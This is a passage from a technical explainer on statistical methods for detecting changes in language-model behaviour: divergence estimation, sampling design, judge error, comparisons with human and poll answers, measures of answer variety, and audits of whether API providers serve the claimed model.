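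Because its constant is unknown, the rule gives the rate at which the number of clusters should grow, but not how many to use. The cube root of 5,000 is about 17, but this doesn't establish that 500 clusters are too many. The bound is also pessimistic when a few clusters hold most of the answers. If the cluster probabilities fall off as $1/i^2$, the main sampling term grows with the logarithm of $k$ instead of its square root. In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues used this to justify using many clusters on real data.

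The $1/k$ term offers limited reassurance for safety testing because it assumes an ideal set of clusters, in which texts are grouped by the ratio of their probabilities under the two models. Dangerous doses would then have their own cluster, but a tester who knew these likelihood ratios would not need clusters. K-means groups texts by their position in the embedding, so the guarantee does not cover it.

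The theory alone cannot rule out that even the best clusters hide a change as small as Q2's. Pillutla and colleagues also give a version of the clustering bound with explicit constants. Under this bound, the best 500 clusters lose at most $(\log 2)/250$, or 0.0028 nats, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Q2's entire divergence from the old model is 0.0025 nats. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss can be smaller. In the dose example, four well-chosen clusters lose nothing.

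### Clusters that the sample misses

Small samples also leave some clusters empty. The total probability of the outcomes absent from a sample is called its *missing mass*, and it averages at most about $k/n$. A sample of 1,000 answers from the old model has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous dose. If it contains none and the new model gives at least one, the estimated $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is infinite.

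The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant to every cluster's count. Pillutla and colleagues add one half, and Liu and colleagues found that this generally reduced the error on both artificial and real data. But smoothing can distort the estimated rates of rare harms. If 100 answers from each model contain no dangerous dose, adding one half to each of four outcome counts gives both models an estimated harmful rate of 0.5/102, or about 0.5%, which is five times the old model's true rate and less than half of Q2's.

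Smoothing probably also explains why advice about small samples conflicts. Liu and colleagues warn that small samples make distributions look further apart than they are, while Pillutla and colleagues warn that they make the MAUVE score too optimistic, so the distributions look closer. Adding one half to the count in each of 500 clusters shrinks every difference in frequency by 20% at 1,000 answers but by only 5% at 5,000. This shrinkage can outweigh the differences caused by chance when two distributions are very different, as human text and GPT-2's often were. A model and its update usually have nearly the same distribution, so chance differences dominate and small samples exaggerate the change.

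Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts from each distribution, and they used 5,000. Even with 5,000, the scores for the two largest GPT-2 models with nucleus sampling differed by only 0.003 (0.952 and 0.955), with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004 over five runs. They advise comparing scores rather than interpreting a single one, and using more samples or more random seeds when the differences are small.

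### Wasserstein distance and MMD

Embedding distances need no clusters, but the Wasserstein distance can need very large samples when the embeddings have many dimensions. The distance is small only if most points in each set have a near neighbour in the other, and in many dimensions even large samples leave most points far from their nearest neighbour. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) describes the classic result that the distance between a sample of $n$ points and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ when the data fill $d$ dimensions and $d$ is more than 2, so halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as many samples.

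| Comparison | Error shrinks as | Extra samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, one behaviour score | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Wasserstein, 5 dimensions | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| Wasserstein, 10 dimensions | $n^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Wasserstein, 20 dimensions | $n^{-1/20}$ | about a million times |
| MMD with a bounded kernel | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

Answers embedded in 1,000 coordinates probably don't vary in 1,000 independent directions. If they did, a comparison would need impractically many samples. Weed and Bach prove that the rate at which the error falls as samples are added depends on the *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which can be far below the number of coordinates. If the answers lie close to a curved five-dimensional surface, the five-dimensional rate applies. Weed and Bach also show that the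 error can fall much faster at small sample sizes than at large ones. This can happen when answers form a few tight groups, because at first most of the error comes from how many answers land in each group, and only later from the detail inside the groups.

A tester can roughly estimate how fast the error shrinks as the number of answers $n$ grows by comparing the old model with itself at two sample sizes. Using four times as many answers should halve the distance if the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, but cut it by only 24% at the five-dimensional rate of $n^{-1/5}$ and by 13% at the ten-dimensional rate of $n^{-1/10}$.

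Slow convergence hinders measuring the size of a change more than detecting one. Weed and Bach prove that the Wasserstein distance varies very little around its average from sample to sample. As with KL, a large distance between two samples from the same model is tolerable if it stays about the same, because an unusually large value can still be detected.

MMD avoids the dependence on dimension because it compares only average features, and averages settle down at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Suppose every answer has similarity 1 to itself, and $\kappa$ is the average similarity of two separate answers from the model. The squared distance between the average features of two samples from that model is then, on average,

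$$\frac{2(1-\kappa)}{n}.$$

Leaving out the pairs that match an answer with itself removes this amount but not the random variation, so for identical models the estimate averages zero and is sometimes negative.

A small difference can take many answers to detect even when the noise falls at a fast rate. With the kernel that sorts answers into the four outcome types, Q2's squared MMD from the old model is 0.0002 and the noise is about $1.08/n$, so the two are equal at about 5,400 answers a side. With the pass/fail kernel, the squared MMD is only 0.0001, but the noise falls to about $0.012/n$, so the two are equal at about 120 answers a side. Most of the noise in the finer comparison comes from harmless variation between full answers, partial answers and refusals, which the pass/fail test ignores. A tester who knows which harm to look for can therefore use far fewer answers.

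### More prompts or more answers per prompt

The sample size in all these formulas is the number of independent answers. Ten answers to one prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence about a model's general behavior, because anything peculiar to that prompt affects all ten. If a model is weak against requests phrased as fiction, repeating one such request will confirm the weakness but will show nothing about requests phrased as homework.

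Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from all the prompts that it might have contained. If a tester asks each of $m$ prompts $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right).$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the prompts' true average scores, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of repeated answers to one prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term, while adding prompts reduces both terms.

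The table gives the standard error of the estimated failure rate, in percentage points, for a model that fails half the time overall and a budget of 1,000 answers. Its three rows show different ways the failures might be spread over prompts. The middle row is Miller's example, where $V_{\text{between}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 1/6.

| How failures are spread | 1,000 prompts, once each | 100 prompts, ten times each |
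|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails half the time | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Failure rates range evenly from 0 to 100% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Half the prompts always fail, half never do | 1.6 | 5.0 |

For a fixed number of answers, spreading them over more prompts never reduces precision. In the middle row, asking 100 prompts ten times each is only as precise as asking 250 prompts once each. Most of Larsen's harmful prompts got the same label every time, so results in real safety tests probably vary a lot between prompts.

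The more serious mistake is to run 100 prompts ten times each and then calculate the standard error as if the 1,000 answers were independent. In the middle row, the reported standard error would be 1.6 points instead of 3.2, and a 95% confidence interval would contain the true rate only about two thirds of the time. The remedy is to average the answers to each prompt first and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

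Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller reports that on a test with 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 maths problems into ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the naive one. A safety test that rewords each harmful request in twenty ways needs the same correction.

Repeats are still necessary for estimating the output distribution of a single prompt or finding a rare harm. They also help when good prompts are scarce. In Miller's example, with a fixed list of prompts, asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

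Setting the temperature to 0 is not a substitute for repeats. Miller points out that it can turn variation within prompts into variation between them, which repeats cannot reduce, and can also change the average. For example, if a model choosing between a safe and a harmful one-word answer picks the harmful one 40% of the time on every prompt, greedy decoding would lower its failure rate from 40% to 0%.

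### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When both models answer the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The variation in the difference between the models remains. Suppose that failure rates again range evenly from 0 to 100%, but that the two models' rates on a given prompt typically differ by only 10 points. With 1,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points for 1,000 prompts asked once and 2.1 points for 100 prompts asked ten times, so repeating prompts barely reduces precision. If each model answered a separate set of 100 prompts ten times, the standard error would be 4.5 points.

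*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured these components for many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from resampling answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The paper's tests are mostly of maths and coding, and repeats may help less in a safety test where an update changes behaviour on only a handful of prompts.

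The best balance between more prompts and more samples per prompt depends on what the tester measures as well as the prompts. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that resampling accounted for 11% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, and the prompt accounted for 36%. For the number of ideas, resampling accounted for 34% of the variance and the prompt for 4%. A small pilot, perhaps 50 prompts asked ten times each, lets a tester estimate both sources of variance before spending the full budget.

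### Errors that more answers leave in place

A larger sample does not correct for a judge's bias. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings made up 44% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements over particular answers made up another 17%. Asking the same judge to score the same answer again made almost no difference.

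The most efficient improvement was therefore to add judges. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the projected standard error by 49%, with nine judgements per answer instead of one. Adding two more wordings and running every combination eight times cut it by only another 5%, with 120 judgements per answer. In simulations, ordinary confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of test items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still contained the judge's error.

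The best use of a budget differs from test to test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key and no judge, the questions accounted for 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and, once those ran out, new wordings. Messing also recommends a small pilot with the judges and prompts that the tester might realistically choose.

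### A procedure for a fair comparison

The steps below apply to any of the divergences. The tester needs an old model, a new model and one list of prompts.

1. Collect the same number of answers from each model, on the same prompts and at the same settings. With unequal samples of $n$ and $n'$, the plug-in bias is $\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)$. With 100 clusters and 5,000 answers from the old model, a candidate with 1,000 answers gets a bias of 0.06 nats and one with 5,000 gets 0.02, so the candidate with fewer answers looks more changed.
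2. Run the old model again on the same prompts and compare the two runs. This *same-model baseline* shows what the divergence looks like when nothing has changed. Splitting one run in half by prompt is not equivalent, because the halves then contain different prompts and will usually differ more than two runs on the same list.
3. Use a *permutation test* to decide whether the new model differs. For each prompt, put both models' answers together, deal them back at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the divergence. After 999 such shuffles, the p-value is the share of the 1,000 results, counting the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. Shuffling within prompts keeps the test from mistaking differences between prompts for differences between models.
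4. Use a *bootstrap* to put an interval around a difference in failure rates or average scores. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all of both models' answers to each prompt together, recompute the difference, and repeat. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.
5. Repeat the clustering with at least five random seeds, average the scores, and report how much they vary. The shuffles in step 3 can reuse the same clusters, because k-means works on the combined answers and takes no account of which model wrote them.

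The bootstrap is a poor way to test whether a divergence is zero. Resampling adds more plug-in bias to an estimate that is already biased, so the interval will usually lie entirely above zero even when the models are identical. For a simple average score, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because the variance formula gives the same answer.

Pairing results by prompt can determine whether a comparison detects a difference. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 problems of the coding test SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. A paired bootstrap showed a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each problem's results over five successive versions of the models raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

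## Human answers as the reference

With enough samples, a tester can accurately measure how far a model is from its reference, but this doesn't show whether the reference is worth matching. Human answers are a popular choice, but matching them more closely doesn't always make a model safer. They are a sensible standard for the range of opinions a model expresses, for example, but a poor one for how often it gives dangerous advice.

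### The closer-to-human argument

The argument that a more human-like model is safer needs three premises:

1. People's answers are acceptable.
2. The distance measure responds to the differences that matter.
3. A small distance means little extra harm.

Total variation shows how they fit together. If $F$ is the set of unacceptable answers to a prompt, $P$ the human distribution and $Q$ the model's, then

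$$Q(F) \le P(F) + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The model's failure rate can exceed the human one by no more than the distance between their answer distributions. This limit is reassuring only if the human failure rate, $P(F)$, is low. The tester must also measure the distance in a way that distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones, which an embedding may not do. Even a small distance can matter. Q2 was only 0.01 from the old model but gave eleven times as many dangerous doses.

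Human answers are often a poor reference for safety, because people write abuse, repeat prejudices and make mistakes. Suppose that 5% of people's answers to a question about a drug dose are dangerous. A model that copied people perfectly would be at distance 0 from the human distribution and would give a dangerous answer 5% of the time. A model that never gave a dangerous answer would be at a distance of at least 0.05, so a model can get closer only by giving some dangerous answers.

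Matching people can also conflict with accuracy. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict people's answers, including answers to factual questions. If 30% of people get such a question wrong, a model that always answers correctly has a total variation distance of 0.30 from the human answers.

Matching human answers can also make a model unfair. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used survey questions such as whether people agree that men make better business executives than women. A model that matched a country's answers would agree as often as people there do. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, warn that a model that represents people perfectly may copy their biases too. They offer their scores for investigating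 models, not as a target to optimize.

A tester can delete the unacceptable human answers from the reference and compare the model with the rest. In the dose example, the edited reference is 0.05 from the original, and no model without dangerous answers can get closer to the original than that. But someone has to decide which answers are unacceptable, as they would for a pass/fail test.

Human answers are most useful as a guide to how acceptable answers should vary, but the tester still has to choose which people to compare with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science* about how readily models agree with their users, researchers point out that people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. People expect different levels of agreement from each role, so no single human baseline fits.

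### Comparisons with opinion polls

Comparing a model's output distribution with opinion surveys can reveal that it would give nearly every user the same view on a question that divides people. Durmus and colleagues asked a model from Anthropic whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35%, while 41% of people in the US, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it. No test of single answers could reveal this, because either answer is acceptable.

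Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

They chose the Wasserstein distance because most of the options have an order, which total variation and KL divergence ignore. With the $N_q$ options of question $q$ numbered in order, the score over a set of questions $S$ is

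$$A = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{q \in S} \left( 1 - \frac{W(P_q, Q_q)}{N_q - 1} \right).$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the public are always at opposite ends of the scale.

Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer in its opinions to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers matched the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it put 99% on approving of Joe Biden. Real Democrats disagree with one another, while the model's answers hardly varied. A tester who looked only at the most common answer would miss this difference and call the model highly representative of Democrats.

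Comparing averages can miss a model's failure to reproduce the spread of human answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares models with human survey answers, includes an artificial baseline that always gives the average human response. If half of people choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5, this baseline answers 3 every time. It matches the human average, although nobody chose 3.

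A high score on this measure does not show that a model has learned what people think. Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that gives every option the same probability scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most common answer scores 0.67. This may explain why Ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scored higher than the other eight models in the study with every ideological and income group, between 0.79 and 0.83. When the researchers told models which group to imitate, most of the others moved closer to that group, but Ada did not. Ada may have spread its probability widely across the options, with little change from one question to the next.

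Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. Their score for a country, over $n$ questions, is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \left( 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(P_q, Q_q)} \right).$$

The *Jensen–Shannon distance* is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and *CultureBank* (2024) gives its formula for the same questions. This distance ignores the order of the answer options. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers more similar to those of Russians.

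Such a score depends heavily on the formula used. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts on a security survey, and the agreement looked high under a Jensen–Shannon score but lower under one based on the chi-square statistic. A score is easier to interpret when compared with the score between two groups of people, as Santurkar and colleagues did in their climate-change comparison.

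A model can match the public's range of opinion without giving balanced answers. If a question splits people evenly, a model that argues for each side half the time matches them exactly, even though each user hears only one side, while a model that always sets out both sides matches them badly. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, their model chose "Depends on the situation" 67% of the time, which increases its distance from people who took a side. Setting out both sides is probably the better behaviour for a chatbot, so a large distance from public opinion is a reason to read the answers before calling the model biased.

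### Stated percentages and sampled answers

The result also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to represent groups such as Democrats or the people of a country. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters, as the earlier studies had, but also had each model write 30 answers in a row or state the percentages. They scored each method by the average total variation distance between the model's distribution and the real group's.

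| Method | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
| GPT-4, letter probabilities | 0.550 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.363 |
| The group's most common answer every time | 0.712 |

GPT-4's stated percentages were better than an even spread, but its letter probabilities were much worse. Part of the difference between the first two rows may be sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the real distribution would score 0.115. Models showed the same pattern with a biased coin. When told its exact bias, they could state it and write out a plausible series of flips, but the probabilities they gave to "heads" and "tails" were far off.

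Meister and colleagues conclude that letter probabilities are misleading and underestimate what models can do, which is right for a researcher who wants to predict a survey. A safety tester, however, needs to know what users will receive. When a model gives a one-letter answer at temperature 1, the letter probabilities are how often each answer comes up. A model might correctly estimate that 41% of Americans put a strong economy first, yet give democracy as its own answer 99% of the time. Testing the model by its estimates would hide the one-sidedness that the tester is looking for.

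People also have trouble estimating a group's opinions. When crowdworkers estimated the percentages on two of the three sets of questions, their average total variation was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues do not find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing the views of the opposite party.

A model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it says in ordinary conversation. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they changed the prompt template and shuffled the options, but Meister and colleagues cite research in which models expressed different opinions in free text. Developers train models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested rarely chose the option to refuse, in some cases only 1% to 2% of the time. The multiple-choice format may therefore draw out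 opinions that a model would not volunteer to a user. A safety tester should ask the questions as users would, in several wordings, and have a judge sort the free-text answers by the view they express.

### Predicting what groups of people say

*SimBench* is a broader test of this kind, covering 20 datasets that range from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and economic choices. Its score avoids the problem with ada by measuring the improvement over an even spread, $U$:

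$$100 \left( 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P, U)} \right).$$

A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. In practice, Hu, Baumann and colleagues replace each question's denominator with the average over the dataset, because a question's own denominator is close to zero when people split almost evenly.

The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason made little difference. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, which may score higher.

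Even the best models often scored below 0 on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The benchmark asks chat models to state percentages for a group that the prompt describes, so a low score means the model predicted the group badly. Even if a good model should differ from people on these traits, a low score is not a sign of safety, because it is weak evidence of whether the model itself would manipulate anyone.

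The benchmark also suggests how training narrows a model's answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared 13 models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On questions where people largely agree, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. This gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score on the most divisive questions.

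The researchers explain this with the two directions of KL divergence. Training on human text minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model})$, which penalizes a model for missing things people write. Training on human feedback minimizes a divergence in the other direction, so a model can concentrate on one highly rated answer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers used letter probabilities for the untuned models and stated percentages for the tuned ones, so some of the difference may come from the method.

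Telling a model whom to represent can replace one distortion with another. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as someone from Russia would, the probability it gave to calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8% to 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians gave that answer, while 42% called it acceptable, an answer the model gave a probability of 0.5%. Meister and colleagues found that 33% of real Democrats said they were very unlikely to read a given book, but models playing Democrats gave that answer only 13% of the time. Giving the models real answers to five similar questions reduced the stereotyping. On *SimBench*, scores fell most when the prompt described people by how religious they were.

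Developers can train a model to match human answers more closely. Jo (2026) found in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that the effects of this training carry over to new questions in the same domain and to related topics. But the training can also have unexpected side effects, including a loss of creative ability, so a model that matches opinion polls better may be worse at open-ended writing.

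### Loss of variety

Open-ended requests have no fixed list of options, so researchers measure variety by how similar the answers are to one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and averaged the cosine similarity of all the pairs. They describe 25 of the models in detail.

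In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Each answer may be good on its own, so a pass/fail test would not detect the similarity. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who keep reading such similar text will start to think more alike, and that using several models together may add little variety.

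Two answers can have a similarity of 0.8 without sharing an idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that *Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarity scores only with those of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls this a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.) They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original paper, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

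Counting ideas avoids the embedding altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. If idea $i$ has a share $p_i$, the *effective number* of ideas is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

which equals 3 when three ideas are equally common. Among answers that settled on a single metaphor, it was only 1.86. Even this does not prove that the models are less varied than people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity.

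In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with people's. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a chat dataset written by volunteers, with about three human answers per prompt, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from 23 open models.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
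| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The gap of 0.200 between the first and last rows comes from comparing one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this by arguing that many users consult the same model but hear from many different people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and reduces the gap to 0.093. It appeared in every language except Basque, where people's answers were more alike than the models'.

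The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the same-model gap, which also appeared with two other embeddings and in a count of shared character strings. The paper reports these checks only for the same-model comparison, so length could explain some of the smaller gap.

Wenger and Kenett (2025) also found that models as a group vary much less than people on tests of creativity (*We're Different, We're the Same*). In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), every group of simulated writers was less varied than every group of human writers, including people who had used AI to come up with ideas.

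Human samples like these are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. A tester who buys human answers without checking that people wrote them may end up comparing a model's outputs with those of other models.

Models may be becoming more similar to one another. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*. When models were asked for unusual uses for objects such as a shoe, the average cosine distance between answers from different providers' models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues did not control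 for length, and their embedding model discards everything after 256 tokens by default, so a change in how models format or open their answers could explain part of the trend.

Users and developers can increase variety, up to a point. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity*, raising the temperature increased variety until it levelled off just below that of the least varied human group. The models came close to human variety only by writing less fluently. Davey and colleagues found that some of the smallest models looked varied in Japanese and Basque because they produced gibberish. A tester who measures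 variety therefore also needs a pass/fail test of whether each answer makes sense.

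## Testing whether a model's behaviour has changed

Comparing a model's answers with its own earlier ones is more convenient than comparing them with people's. The tester runs the old and new models on the same prompts, then uses a *two-sample test* to check whether both sets of answers could have come from one distribution. Such tests are useful to outsiders because companies often change a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial *endpoints* (addresses where a company serves a model to other programs) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. One company told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

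### How a two-sample test works

The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that nothing has changed. Researchers define "no change" differently. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are the same as before. For most of the tests below, it is that the model's output distributions on a chosen set of prompts are the same, which can be true even if the parameters have changed.

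The tester measures a divergence between the two samples, then uses a permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the models, to see whether chance alone could explain the difference. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis that the two models have the same output distribution.

The threshold sets the *false-positive rate*, the probability of reporting a change when there is none. The tester cannot set the power directly, because it also depends on the size and kind of change. In the drug-dose example, a test that counts refusals reaches 80% power against Q1 with about 30 answers from each model. A test that counts dangerous doses needs about 1,000 answers from each model for the same power against Q2, and with 100 it would almost always miss the change. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore informative only alongside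 the size of change the test could have detected.

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks an unchanged model every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a far stricter rule for its hourly monitoring, reporting a change only when the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average.

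### Auditing the companies that serve a model

Gao and colleagues used two-sample tests to check whether companies offering Meta's Llama models were serving the published versions. A company might *quantize* a model, storing its parameters at lower precision to save money. It might also add a *watermark*, a slight bias in the choice of tokens that makes the text identifiable later.

*Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* first measured the test's power on models altered for the study. In each test, the models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages for up to 50 tokens. The test statistic was MMD with the *Hamming kernel*, which matches tokens. With an average of 10 continuations per passage from each model, the median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones,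 the mildest form of quantization tested.

The test could detect fine-tuning even on prompts unrelated to the training data. After Llama 3 8B was trained on one pass through 1,000 coding examples, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a narrow update without knowing its purpose. But a change in these continuations does not show whether the model has become more willing to help with a crime.

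The audit covered 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Because 16-bit parameters are widely used and accepted, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit model. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity. Asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave the same publisher and year in all three answers printed in the paper, while the original model's answers varied. On the Wikipedia task, this endpoint's answers were about as far from the original model's as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were.

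### Missed substitutions and false alarms

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to smaller quantized models and found that its power stayed below 20%. It was usually close to 5%, the level expected from a test that cannot detect the change. This is hard to reconcile with the original median of 77.4%, since the prompts, answer length and temperature were much the same. Testers should measure the power on the model they are testing instead of relying on either figure.

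The test did better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by mixing the quantized model's answers with the original model's. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test's power fell to about 5%. This is because, if a share $s$ of answers comes from a substitute, the average features move only a share $s$ of the way towards the substitute's. The squared MMD therefore shrinks to $s^2$ of its full value, which is 4% at 20% substitution.

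Cai and colleagues also warn of false alarms, because the same model can give noticeably different answers on companies' servers that use different software and hardware. On 100 prompts with greedy decoding, no commercial service's output exactly matched the output of the same model on the researchers' own machines. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct in such cases because the distributions differ, but it does not prove that the company has swapped the model.

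Such hosting differences can be harmful. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A user would want to know about this even though the model's parameters had not changed.

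*DiFR* offers a more sensitive check for auditors who have the model's parameters. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, so the auditor can recompute which token the provider should have drawn at each step. More than 98% of tokens match when both run the model correctly, and mismatches usually occur where two tokens were nearly tied. The method distinguished a 4-bit quantized model from the correctly served one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An outside auditor of a closed model like Claude can't use it, because only the developer has the parameters.

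For closed models, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, obtained high power from very short answers. They ask a model to pick an option from a small set, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Each model has its own favourites. The audit uses five such prompts, asks each 50 times, and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the official service. A chi-squared test gives a p-value $p_j$ for each prompt, and the five are combined through

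$$T = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right].$$

With this formula, one prompt with a very low p-value is enough to make the combined p-value low. If four prompts have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, the combined p-value is 0.0005.

The researchers tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 recent models as another. Even for the pair that was hardest to tell apart, the average p-value was about 0.005. An audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. But all 240 cases involved a different model, which is easier to detect than a quantized copy of the right one. Changing a setting such as the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) could also make an honest service fail, and the test cannot identify the cause. The test also measures preferences for certain colours or numbers, which are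 not safety properties. A failed audit is therefore a reason to run safety tests on whatever the company is serving.

### A sequential test for a model that keeps changing

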